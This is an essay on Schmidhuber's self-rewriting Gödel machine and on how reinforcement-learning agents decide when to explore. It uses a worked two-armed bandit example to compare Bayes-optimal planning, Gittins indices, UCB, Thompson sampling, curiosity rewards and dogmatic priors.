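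Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", but it need not be the best possible rewrite. For example, e' passes if the machine would have to wait nine pulls for the better plan, even though that plan would earn about 0.155 more if the machine started it immediately. The slower the proof searcher, the less the machine gains by waiting, so a mediocre experiment passes more easily. The reasoning is sound, because a machine with a slow searcher really would do worse by waiting. Which rewrites count as optimal therefore depends on the initial program, as Schmidhuber acknowledges.

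The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any experiment, let alone a good one. It applies only once the machine has found a proof. A machine that never proves a target theorem satisfies the guarantee trivially and may choose arm A forever.

For the theorem to be a reliable guide to actual rewards, the axioms must be true of the machine's surroundings as well as consistent with one another. A programmer could write an axiom that gives B a 0.3 chance of being good when every arm of that type is in fact poor. The axiom causes no contradiction, and the machine can derive the target theorem from it, but the trial will lose reward on average.

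The switchprog considered so far deletes the proof searcher. If it leaves the searcher running instead, both sides of the target theorem include later rewrites. The machine can then start the trial now and replace e' when it finds something better, so it gives up less by not waiting. But to rely on those later rewrites, it has to prove something about how its modified version will choose them, which raises further difficulties.

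Schmidhuber expects that small rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones. His example is a trip to the supermarket. At eight in the evening, an agent has nothing in the fridge and the shops close at half past. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can presumably prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves right away, and that a rewrite sending it to the shop lets it plan the route and the next day later. An experiment can have a deadline too. The machine loses little by delaying the trial of B while enough pulls remain, but once fewer than nine are left, the plan is no longer worth starting.

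### Rewrites that do no harm

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, which differs from the original only in using ≥ instead of >. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. The optimality theorem still holds in a weaker form, in which running switchprog is at least as good as waiting. He uses the relaxed target theorem in the supermarket example.

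The strict and relaxed theorems differ by only one symbol, but the difference matters more for experiments than that might suggest. By Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers expected utility, but it raises expected utility only if some possible result would change the choice. Suppose that the machine could watch somebody else pull B without losing any reward or time. Under the relaxed theorem, it would only need to prove that the conditions of Good's theorem held and that e' would use the result correctly. It would not need a prior for B. Under the strict theorem, it would also have to prove that it might see a result that would make it change arms, which requires knowing quite a lot about B.

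Most experiments sacrifice some reward, however, and the relaxed theorem hardly helps with those. If a trial uses up a pull, the machine still has to show that the expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With nine pulls left, the trial has a net expected gain of 0.01 and passes both tests, but with eight it has a net expected loss of 0.015 and fails both.

A drawback of the relaxed theorem is that it allows the machine to switch between two equally good programs, and to switch back if it can prove again that they are equally good. Each rewrite takes a little time, so a utility function that counts time would normally prevent this. If the utility function ignores time, the test doesn't stop the machine from switching indefinitely.

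### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

A Gödel machine may never be able to make some useful rewrites, however much time it has, because any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove any target theorem. In an interview-style article, he stresses that the design is no more powerful than an ordinary computer and cannot overcome any of these limits.

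A missing axiom is probably a more common obstacle to experiments than Gödel's theorem. Suppose the axioms state that B is either good or poor, but give no probability for either. The gain from the trial is 7.35q − 1.92, which is positive for some values of q and negative for others, so the machine cannot prove whether the trial is useful. Without a proof, it keeps e and goes on choosing A. It would do so even if B were good and a thousand pulls remained, although the gain would then be positive for any q above roughly 0.23.

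Schmidhuber does not think such limits should worry us, because if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This seems right about mathematics, where an unprovable theorem is unprovable for everyone who works with the same axioms, but it is less convincing about experiments. People often try an unfamiliar café without being able to prove that the visit is worthwhile, and they learn something they could not have learned from a proof. The machine can do the same only if its initial e already explores, or if somebody has given it axioms that justify a trial.

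Another objection relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function that the program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. "Earns more reward than e" looks like a property that no procedure can decide for every program. On the strictest reading, a machine could then prove only trivial improvements.

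Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life will meet only a limited number of events. He adds that many results in machine learning are trivial in Rice's sense, though scientists do not regard them as trivial. He also argues that we usually can't tell in advance whether a provable improvement exists. People have traditionally done research to find out, and the machine can do that work itself.

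The first point is sound for the two-arm problem. Twenty pulls of B can produce about a million sequences of successes and failures, and a computer could check e' against all of them, though the proof doesn't require this. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but the machine can still analyse many particular programs.

A finite lifetime helps less with the right side of the target theorem, which depends on everything the proof searcher would do in the rest of its life. The searcher would take a finite number of steps, so the right side is still decidable. But often the quickest way to find out what a program will do is to run it, and running the searcher takes as long as waiting for its results, so the calculation may be too slow to be useful. The limit of 0.09 a pull makes this calculation unnecessary in the two-arm problem, and a machine in a more complex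 environment would need similar limits.

The case Schmidhuber describes as straightforward has little to do with exploration. He imagines a machine whose initial e is a very general method designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which goes through a long set-up phase before it acts. In this machine's environment, pressing a lever repeatedly brings the maximum reward. With simple enough axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should break off the set-up phase and start pressing. The machine has nothing to find out, because the axioms already specify which action brings the most reward. To prove that an experiment is useful, the machine needs axioms about how likely various unknown alternatives are, which are much harder to write down with confidence.

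### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) wrote in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* that, to the best of their knowledge, no full implementation had existed before. They built a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a computer, to run code that can read and change itself. In the process, they found three difficulties with the original specification. Its utility function was tricky to program because it adds up rewards over future time steps. Its target theorem did not make the link between switchbit and switchprog explicit. It was also not obvious how s should encode the environment, the probabilities, the lifetime and the rewards.

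Their solution uses continuations. A continuation is a representation of what a program is still going to do, and it takes the place of the list of future time steps. The new target theorem compares two of them:

u( s, {wait until t; switchprog()} ) > u( s, {scheduler()} )

The scheduler divides time between e and the proof searcher, so the right side again stands for carrying on as before. There is no switchbit, and switchprog now appears in the theorem.

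This version also shows more clearly how an experiment's result enters the calculation. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber take the reward function from the machine's current state, so a rewrite cannot pass by changing what counts as reward. But they take the model of the environment from the future state that the machine is evaluating. When e' pulls B and succeeds, that future state contains a higher probability that B is good, and the machine uses that probability to evaluate the remaining pulls.

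Taken literally, this seems to let a switchprog write into s that B is certain to succeed, without pulling B. The machine would then evaluate the future with the false model. The paper protects the reward function against such rewrites but does not discuss protecting the model. An implementation would presumably have to require that the model change only by Bayes' theorem applied to actual inputs.

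Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways of searching for a proof. The machine can derive theorems from the axioms until one matches the target theorem, or it can generate a candidate switchprog and run both continuations on a copy of its state until it can tell which is better or time runs out. They regard the second method as safe because the copy is a sandbox, where a program can't affect the real machine. But the sandbox contains only the machine's model of arm B, so running e' there gives only the trial's value under that model. The machine still has to pull the real arm to learn anything about it.

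They also argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher only takes a fixed share of the processing time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for it. They warn that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine towards a poor program.

The pair published a second paper, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, in 2012. A year later, Steunebrink described the state of the project to Muehlhauser in the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His virtual machine, Sleight, lets a running program inspect and change its own code, its variables and its list of pending calls. Sleight divides the program's work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer could be interrupted about 50 million times a second.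 He thought the technical problem of giving a machine access to itself at any time had been solved.

The proving part was much less advanced. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was still encoding the system's operational semantics, the exact rules for what each instruction does, inside a program that the system itself runs. These rules correspond to the hardware axioms, and no proof about e' can begin without them. He mentioned Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, as a possible obstacle. He was also curious to see how existing theorem provers would handle code that includes the prover and runs while they reason about it, which he described as still to come.

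Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports that a machine proved any target theorem, including one about an experiment. Zhang, who knew of the 2012 paper, thought a practical version looked "still a ways away", and there seems to be no later report of a proved rewrite. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was not too optimistic about programming an "ultimate algorithm" and waiting for it to improve itself. He was also working on a different system, AERA, which he hoped would grow from a small initial program, and he expected that people would have to test and correct it as it grew.

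## How reinforcement learning decides when to explore

No Gödel machine seems to have proved that it should run an experiment, but ordinary reinforcement learners run experiments all the time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) surveyed how they decide when to do so, seven years before Schmidhuber's first report on the Gödel machine. Some methods came with proofs, but only for very simple problems. Others had no formal justification, and people used them because they needed little computation and worked reasonably well.

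### Planning over beliefs

In the two-arm problem, the agent's best move depends on how many pulls it has left, n, and on the probability it currently gives to B being good, b. Planning over beliefs means treating this pair as the state of the game, much as a chess program treats the position on the board. Pulling A earns 0.6 and leaves b unchanged. Pulling B succeeds with probability m(b) = 0.2 + 0.7b, and by Bayes' theorem the result either raises b to b⁺ or lowers it to b⁻. If V(n, b) is the highest expected total that the agent can get from this state, then

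V(n, b) = max { 0.6 + V(n−1, b),  m(b) × [1 + V(n−1, b⁺)] + (1 − m(b)) × V(n−1, b⁻) }

with V(0, b) = 0. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the reward for the best next action plus the value of the state that follows. The agent can solve it by starting with one pull left and working backwards to twenty.

The best plan so far, staying on B until its first failure, earns about 12.44, compared with 12.285 for a single trial that settles the choice permanently. Solving the equation gives the Bayes-optimal policy for the agent's prior, which earns about 13.16. Like the other two plans, it returns to A if the first pull of B fails. After a first success, it stays on B as long as B has succeeded at least as often as it has failed. Later it becomes slightly stricter and returns to A after three successes and three failures.

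Suppose B succeeds once and then fails. The probability that B is good is about 0.19, and its expected reward is only 0.336, but the optimal policy still pulls B a third time. That pull loses 0.264 on average but raises the expected total reward from the next seventeen choices by about 0.69. The equation contains no separate bonus for learning because V bends upwards like Ramsey's graph and so already includes the value of information. An agent that maximises ordinary reward over belief states therefore explores as much as its prior and horizon justify.

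The same method works when actions also change the agent's situation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a general form of the equation:

V*(b) = max over a of [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V*(τ(b, a, o)) ]

Here b is a probability distribution over the possible states s, which the agent cannot observe directly. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and τ(b, a, o) is the agent's updated belief after it takes action a and observes o. An unknown environment counts as a hidden state that never changes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and replaces a fixed number of pulls.

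Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) illustrate this in *BAMDP Shaping* with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward, or lose 5 points by going to look at a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of being a better food source. If the bush is better, the caterpillar stays there. Otherwise it returns to the weed permanently. To decide whether to look, it has to work out what it would do in each case. If the discount factor γ is small enough, the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay on the weed, even though the caterpillar may never find the best food.

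### One index for each arm

The two-arm equation is easy to solve because only one arm is uncertain. With several unknown arms, the agent's belief state must include every arm's record. If each arm can only succeed or fail, a table covering twenty pulls needs 10,626 belief states for two unknown arms and about 138 billion for ten.

In 1974, J. C. Gittins and D. M. Jones showed that, under certain conditions, an agent can avoid this calculation. It can give each arm a number based only on that arm's own record, now called the Gittins index, and always pull the arm with the highest number. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines the index by imagining a choice between the arm and a safe alternative that always pays λ. The index is the value of λ at which the agent would be equally happy to start with either. For an arm with Σ successes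 in n pulls, where the prior counts as a few imaginary earlier pulls, the arm's advantage over the safe alternative is

V(Σ, n) = max { Σ/n − λ + γ [ (Σ/n) V(Σ+1, n+1) + (1 − Σ/n) V(Σ, n+1) ],  0 }

The index is the lowest λ for which this advantage is zero. A computer can find it by repeatedly trying a value of λ, checking whether the advantage is positive, and halving the range of possible values. Edwards calculated 5,151 indices in just over four minutes.

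Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, published a table of indices for medical treatments that either work or fail. For an untried treatment whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, they give an index of 7.028 at a discount factor of 0.9. This figure is a total over all future patients. A safe reward of λ per step has a total value of λ/(1 − 0.9), or 10λ, so the index is about 0.70 per step. Converting their other figures in the same way gives:

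| Record of the arm | Expected reward | Index, γ = 0.5 | Index, γ = 0.75 | Index, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Nine successes, nine failures | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should prefer an untried arm to a certain reward of 0.65, although it expects only 0.5 from the arm's first pull. After nine successes and nine failures, the expected reward is still 0.5, but the agent has little left to learn and the arm's Gittins index has fallen to 0.54.

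The index also accounts for the possibility that one experiment will lead to another. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, show why this matters with an example. An agent has a prize worth 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two boxes. The first contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability. The second contains 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty. The agent can keep only one prize. If it could open only one box, it should choose the first, for an average gain of 1 instead of 0.6. But because it can open the other box if the first one it tries is empty, it should start with the second box, for an expected 11.4 instead of 11.3. The boxes have indices of 12 and 13 respectively, so opening the box with the higher index first gives the right order, while valuing each experiment as if it were the last gives the wrong one.

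The optimality theorem requires that the arms be independent and that each arm change only when the agent pulls it. Scully and Terenin call the result "rather fragile", although they also describe problems where the index works very well without being optimal. With a fixed horizon, an arm needs a different index for each number of pulls remaining. The robot looking for gasoline breaks the theorem's conditions, because driving to one valley changes how far it is from all the others. In 1996, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that nobody had found an equivalent of the index for problems with delayed rewards. The Bellman equation over beliefs still applies to those problems, but solving it exactly soon becomes impractical.

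### Three cheaper rules

The simplest alternative is epsilon-greedy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as naive but widely used. In the two-arm problem with ε = 0.1, an agent that starts by favouring A picks B once in twenty pulls on average, so it has a 36% chance of never trying B in a run of twenty pulls. Kaelbling and colleagues object that a random choice is as likely to fall on a hopeless option as on a promising one.

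With a fixed ε, the agent eventually tries every arm often enough to find the best one, but it never stops choosing at random. If B is poor, these random choices lose an average of 0.02 per pull, so regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls. A programmer can slow this growth by reducing ε over time, but the right schedule depends on the gaps between the arms, which the agent doesn't know.

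Upper confidence bound rules, or UCB, choose the arm that would be best on an optimistic reading of the evidence. Kaelbling's interval estimation was an early example. It calculates a confidence interval for each arm's success rate and picks the arm with the highest upper limit. In the well-known version that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, for rewards between 0 and 1, the agent first pulls each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest value of

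average reward from the arm + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where t is the total number of pulls so far and nᵢ the number of pulls of arm i. The second term is large for arms with few pulls and grows slowly for any arm that the agent ignores, so every arm gets another chance sooner or later. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best gets at most about 8 ln T / Δ² pulls on average out of T, plus a small constant. Regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of T, and no rule that works well on all such problems can achieve slower growth.

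This guarantee is of little use for short runs. If B is poor, Δ is 0.4 and the limit for twenty pulls is about 150, so it rules out nothing. The rule returns to B on the fifth pull even if B's only trial failed, whereas by then the Bayes-optimal agent gives B a 5% chance of being good and has abandoned it. The two approaches are more alike for agents that value the distant future. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that, for arms with normally distributed rewards, the Gittins index of a very patient agent is almost exactly an upper confidence bound.

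Thompson sampling starts from a prior, like the Bayes-optimal policy, but does no planning over future beliefs. At each step the agent draws one possible environment at random, according to its current probabilities, takes the action that would be best there, and updates the probabilities with the result. In the two-arm problem, B is good with probability 0.3, so the agent pulls B with probability 0.3. If B succeeds, the agent pulls it again with probability 0.66, and if B fails, with probability 0.05. As evidence accumulates, the agent chooses the better arm more often. In 2012, almost eighty years after Thompson proposed the rule, researchers proved that its regret also grows only logarithmically for arms that succeed or fail. But the rule ignores the horizon. An agent that hasn't tried B will still pick it with probability 0.3 on the last pull, when it is too late to use the result.

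Thompson sampling remains popular because it is easy to extend. *Ballad* (2026) uses it to choose between language models that generate heuristics for a search problem. It first tries each language model several times, then samples one plausible average reward for each and picks the one with the highest sample. In larger environments, the agent can sample a complete model of the environment and follow the best policy for that model for a whole episode. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a version that Arumugam and Griffiths built in 2025 from three language models. One proposes a plausible hypothesis about the environment, another acts as if it were true, and the third revises the beliefs afterwards. The system explored efficiently in tasks such as the word game Wordle.

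### Regret and expected utility

Guarantees for these rules usually limit regret in each possible environment, whereas a Gödel machine maximises expected utility across all of them. In the two-arm problem, we can calculate both regret and expected utility for several policies over twenty pulls.

| Policy | Regret if B is good | Regret if B is poor | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 6.00 | 0 | 12.00 |
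| Try B once, keep it after a success | 0.57 | 1.92 | 12.285 |
| Stay on B until its first failure | 3.36 | 0.50 | 12.44 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.64 | 0.64 | 13.16 |
| Always B | 0 | 8.00 | 8.20 |

An agent that knew from the start whether B was good would earn 13.8 on average. A policy's average regret, weighted by the prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, is 13.8 minus its expected total. Minimising average regret is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

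The two aims differ when we want regret to be low in every environment, however unlikely. If the agent gave B only a 5% chance of being good, the Bayes-optimal policy for twenty pulls would never try it, and regret would be 6 if B were good. A UCB rule would try B regardless of the prior, which protects the agent if the prior is wrong but wastes pulls if it is right.

Regret also counts some losses that no sensible agent could have avoided. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on an unfamiliar track. The Bayes-optimal policy brakes a few times to find out how slippery the surface is, so its first attempt is slower than that of a driver who already knew. The time lost to this useful braking counts as regret when the policy is compared with that driver.

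### Rewards for information

Most reinforcement learning programs estimate the value of physical situations and don't include the agent's beliefs in the state. Their estimates therefore leave out the value of information, and programmers often compensate by adding an artificial reward for novelty or surprise. One common method rewards the agent for visiting places where its predictions fail. As Lidayan and colleagues explain, this can leave an agent stuck in front of a television that flips randomly between channels, because the agent can never predict the next picture. Seeing the pictures doesn't help it earn any real reward.

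Schmidhuber, who worked on artificial curiosity long before the Gödel machine, later avoided this problem by rewarding compression progress. The agent's reward is the number of bits by which learning shortens its description of what it has observed. If it has recorded 100 pulls of arm B at one bit each and then learns that B succeeds 90% of the time, it can switch to a code that needs only about 47 bits, for a reward of about 53. After that it earns little more from B, because there is little left to learn. Random television pictures never become easier to compress, so the agent gets no reward for watching them.

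However, compression progress is not directly related to an arm's payoff. If B succeeds only 20% of the time, the agent can still shorten the record to about 72 bits and receive a reward of 28. If B succeeds half the time, the record cannot be shortened, so the agent gets no reward for finding this out, even though it may need this information to choose between the arms.

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have no other reward. They are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes an entropy-seeking agent, which prefers observations it cannot predict, from an information-seeking agent, which prefers observations it expects to change its beliefs about the environment. For a first pull of B, the expected gains are 0.98 bits of entropy and 0.33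 bits of information. Once an agent is sure that B is poor, another pull still gives 0.72 bits of entropy but no information. The entropy-seeking agent would keep pulling B, and random noise would distract it in the same way as the television. According to Orseau's theorems, as given in *AIXIjs* (2017), the entropy-seeking agent eventually does as well as possible by its own measure in environments without randomness, and the information-seeking agent does so in random environments too.

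*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that information-seeking agents never have to balance exploration against exploitation. In the two-arm problem, such an agent would pull B all twenty times, because arm A always gives a reward of 0.6 and teaches it nothing. Its expected total reward would be 8.2, less than if it had never explored.

Lidayan and colleagues suggest a way of using artificial rewards without changing which behaviour is best. They give each possible history h a score φ(h), which can reflect how much the agent has learnt, and pay the bonus

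F(hₜ) = γ φ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

at each step. When we add up these bonuses over a long run, with later ones discounted, each score cancels out except the first. The agent gets a bonus for reaching a better-informed state, but it cannot increase its total by collecting useless surprises. A bonus of this kind can guide a program that doesn't plan over beliefs, and the best learning algorithm for the original rewards remains the best with the bonus included.

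### What a Gödel machine adds

A Gödel machine can start with any of these rules as its e and later replace it with another. If e is epsilon-greedy, for example, the machine may be able to prove that a random choice on the last pull is useless, since no later choice can benefit from the result. It could then rewrite e to take the best-looking arm on that pull.

The Gödel machine also accounts for the time it spends computing, which the usual definition of a Bayes-optimal policy ignores. With ten unknown arms and a table of 138 billion belief states, it might do better to use Thompson sampling than to search for the best policy. Schmidhuber stresses this advantage over Hutter's earlier methods, whose efficiency guarantees ignored a constant factor that could make them very slow. A Gödel machine can reduce this slowdown if it can prove that the change is useful.

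But the machine has no new criterion for deciding when to explore. The target theorem compares expected total reward, which the Bellman equation over beliefs also maximises. With a complete prior and unlimited free computation, the machine would presumably arrive at the Bayes-optimal policy. A regret guarantee cannot replace that calculation. To justify replacing e with a UCB rule, the machine would have to prove that the new rule earns more reward in the time remaining. A limit of 150 bad pulls cannot prove this for a run of only twenty pulls.

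UCB may still be a good choice for the initial e, because it needs no prior. The machine would then try B even if its axioms didn't specify how likely B was to be good. But the same gap in its axioms could prevent it from proving that it should stop, in which case it would return to B on the fifth pull whether or not that was sensible. How much it explored would then depend on the rule its programmer gave it at the start.

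## How the agent's assumptions decide whether it explores

The programmer writes both a Gödel machine's first exploration rule and its axioms, and the axioms can matter more. The environment axioms describe a set M of possible probability distributions, and Schmidhuber's utility formula takes an expectation under a "possibly unknown" member μ of this set. But if μ is unknown, so is the expectation, and the formula alone doesn't specify how to compare two unknown expectations. In the two-arm problem, how the machine compares them determines whether it experiments.

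### What to do about an unknown μ

Let M contain two distributions, one in which arm B is good and one in which it is poor. An agent that always chooses A earns 12 from twenty pulls in either case. The plan of trying B once and keeping it only after a success has a different expected total in each:

- if B is good, 0.9 + 0.9 × 19 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 19 × 0.6 = 17.43
- if B is poor, 0.2 + 0.2 × 19 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 19 × 0.6 = 10.08

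If the axioms state only that μ belongs to M, anything the machine can prove from them, including the target theorem, must be true for every member of M. The trial gains 5.43 under one member and loses 1.92 under the other, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem for the trial. Schmidhuber's example of a theorem that holds "for all μ in M" states that, with probability above 0.998, an input will have a certain value at some point in the next 15,597 steps. A machine might well prove a theorem like this about an action with reliable effects. Proving one about an experiment is harder, because an agent usually experiments when it doesn't know which member of M it is dealing with.

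The worst-case utility function that Schmidhuber also allows values a plan by its lowest expected total under any member of M, so it ranks always choosing A (12) above the trial (10.08). A worst-case machine can prove that A is better, whereas a machine that needs agreement from every member can't prove anything either way. These two machines behave alike if e always chooses A. They come apart if e already includes the trial:

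| How the machine compares plans | If e always chooses A | If e already includes the trial |
|---|---|---|
| One plan must be better under every member of M | Keeps e | Keeps e |
| By the worst member of M | Keeps e | Rewrites e to always choose A |
| By a prior that gives B a 0.3 chance of being good | Rewrites e to include the trial | Keeps e |

The worst-case machine would prefer to stay with A even if it could watch twenty free pulls of B before making its own twenty, and would switch to B only if at least eleven of them succeeded. If B is good, this plan gains almost 6 points. If B is poor, the plan loses about 0.0045 points on average, because a poor arm produces eleven or more successes only about once in 1,800 such series. Under the relaxed target theorem, the machine could prove that watching does no harm, but not that acting on what it saw does no harm.

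It would run some experiments, though. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other gives nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Over twenty pulls, it may earn 0 if it always pulls the left lever, but it earns at least 19 if it starts with the left lever and switches after a zero. The second plan is better in the worst case. It is also at least as good under both members of M, so it passes the relaxed target theorem without any prior. In the two-arm problem, the obstacle to experimenting is that the agent has to give up the known reward of 0.6 from A for something that may be worse.

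A pessimistic machine could instead try to keep its largest possible regret low. Always choosing A risks a regret of 6, if B turns out to be good, while the single trial risks only 1.92, so this machine would prefer the trial. The programmer therefore has to decide whether the machine should guard against low reward or high regret.

The third possibility is a prior over M. As before, the machine can then prove that the trial is worthwhile if q, the probability that B is good, exceeds about 0.26. With the better plans from the Bellman equation, an even lower q is enough. Schmidhuber's gasoline robot has such a prior. He assumes that its environment is drawn from his Speed Prior, which gives low probabilities to environments that take a long time to compute. His remark about experiments with high expected utility and disappointing results makes most sense for a machine with a prior. A programmer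 can get the same effect by giving M a single member, a weighted average of the possibilities, as the axioms in the earlier worked proof did in effect.

### When beliefs are imprecise

An agent may have something between a definite prior and no prior. It might be confident that q lies between 0.2 and 0.4 without having a more exact opinion. The expected gain from the trial then lies between −0.45 and 1.02, so the agent can't tell whether to go ahead. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise and represent them by a set of probability distributions, much like M.

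An agent with imprecise beliefs may have a reason to pay to avoid free evidence. Good's theorem rules this out for agents with precise beliefs, as Molinari (2023) notes in *Trust the Evidence*, but Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories proposed for them.

An example with two coins shows how this can happen. A fair coin lies under a cup, and the agent may take a bet that gains 0.6 if the coin shows heads and loses 0.4 if it shows tails. The bet is worth 0.1 on average. Under a second cup lies another coin, whose probability of showing heads could be anything from 0 to 1 as far as the agent knows. Somebody offers to tell the agent, for free, whether the two coins show the same side.

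If the agent is told that the coins match, the first coin shows heads exactly when the second one does, so the agent's probability for heads on the first coin widens from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same thing happens if it is told that they differ. An agent that judges bets by the worst case will then refuse this one and end up with nothing. It knows in advance that either answer will make it refuse, so it would pay up to 0.1 not to be told. If it had a definite probability for the second coin, hearing the answer could never lower the value of the bet.

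The example assumes that the agent makes a new decision after it hears the answer. If it had committed beforehand to taking the bet whatever the answer, it would still gain 0.1 on average. Bradley and Steele recognise that their result depends on how an agent handles a sequence of decisions, and they expect some disagreement about this. They prefer decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that require it to. A self-modifying agent could presumably write the commitment into e', but it would first have to compare whole plans instead of single choices.

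### Learning that stops too early

With a prior, the machine can prove that a trial is worthwhile, but it still may not find the better arm. Rothschild showed this in a 1974 paper on a firm with unknown demand. The firm chooses from a finite list of prices, values later profits less than earlier ones and follows the best possible policy for its prior, yet it may settle on the worse price and charge it forever. Other economists later extended the result to much more general choices.

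The two-arm problem has the same feature if it runs forever. Suppose a reward on each step counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. Trying B once reduces expected reward by 0.19, but the information adds 0.025 on each later step, or 0.225 in total after discounting, so the agent should try it. If the trial fails, the probability that B is good falls to about 0.05. Even if one more pull would reveal B's true quality, the knowledge would add only about 0.14, while the pull would reduce expected reward by 0.36. The agent therefore goes back to A and stays there, because pulling A gives it no information about B.

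A good arm fails on its first pull one time in ten. At least a tenth of the agents with a good arm B will therefore give it up and lose 0.3 on every step from then on. More patient agents do better. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent may try again after one failure, but it gives up for good if the first two pulls fail, which happens with a good arm one time in a hundred. Continued checking could be worthwhile only for an agent that didn't discount the future at all.

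*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which the environment changes. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives no reward until some unknown step i, and a reward of 1 on every step after that. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never being rewarded, and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) for step i. Its discount factor is 0.9, and the value of a plan is its average discounted reward, so always taking the first action has a value of 0.5.

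The agent should try the second action once at the start, because this raises the value to 0.5875. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the second action will never give a reward is now 102/103. Another trial at any later step has a value of at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent should stick to the first action. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent will never find out.

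AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the same weakness. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), people had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Orseau proved in 2010 that it doesn't, and *AIXIjs* attributes this to too little exploration. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. It doesn't necessarily learn what would have happened if it had acted differently, which it would need to know to notice a mistake.

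This seems less damning given that each decision to stop maximised expected utility under the agent's prior. An agent that kept checking would have earned less on average, but that average is calculated with the agent's own probabilities. If those are badly wrong, the agent may stop before it has seen anything that could correct them.

### A prior that forbids experiments

Leike and Hutter give an extreme example. For any computable policy π, even one as simple as "always choose A", they construct a prior under which AIXI follows π as long as its expected future reward stays above some small number ε. They call this a dogmatic prior.

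The construction needs only one special environment, ν. As long as the agent obeys π, ν behaves just like ξ, the average of all computable environments under an ordinary prior. The first time the agent disobeys, ν starts paying 0 and does so forever. The new prior combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

While the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict the same inputs, so observations leave their relative weights at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). If the agent disobeys, it expects a value of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Disobeying therefore has a value of at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε, so the agent will obey π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so.

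With ε = 0.05, an agent that gets 0.6 from arm A values any other choice at less than 0.048, so it stays with A for life. More generally, Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can trap the agent on any arm whose expected reward isn't zero. Every observation the agent makes fits its beliefs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the average ξ, by pairing each environment with a punishing copy.

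A much weaker assumption than this can stop the agent from trying arm B. Suppose it thinks there is a small chance that B is a trap, and that pulling it ends all rewards, including those from A. With twenty pulls left, the best plan earns about 13.16 if there is no trap, compared with 12 for staying with A, so a trap probability of about 9% is enough to rule out the trial. A longer horizon helps only a little. Even if one pull taught the agent everything about B, it would earn at most 0.69 a step afterwards instead of 0.6, so a trap probability above 13% rules out the trial however many pulls remain. In the ordinary two-arm problem, a long enough horizon justifies a trial for any q above zero. With a possible trap it may not, because a longer horizon also increases the reward the agent could lose.

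In a Gödel machine, a false axiom about such a trap would fit everything the machine observed while it stayed with A. Valid proofs don't help, because the axiom leads the machine to avoid the only observation that could show the axiom is false.

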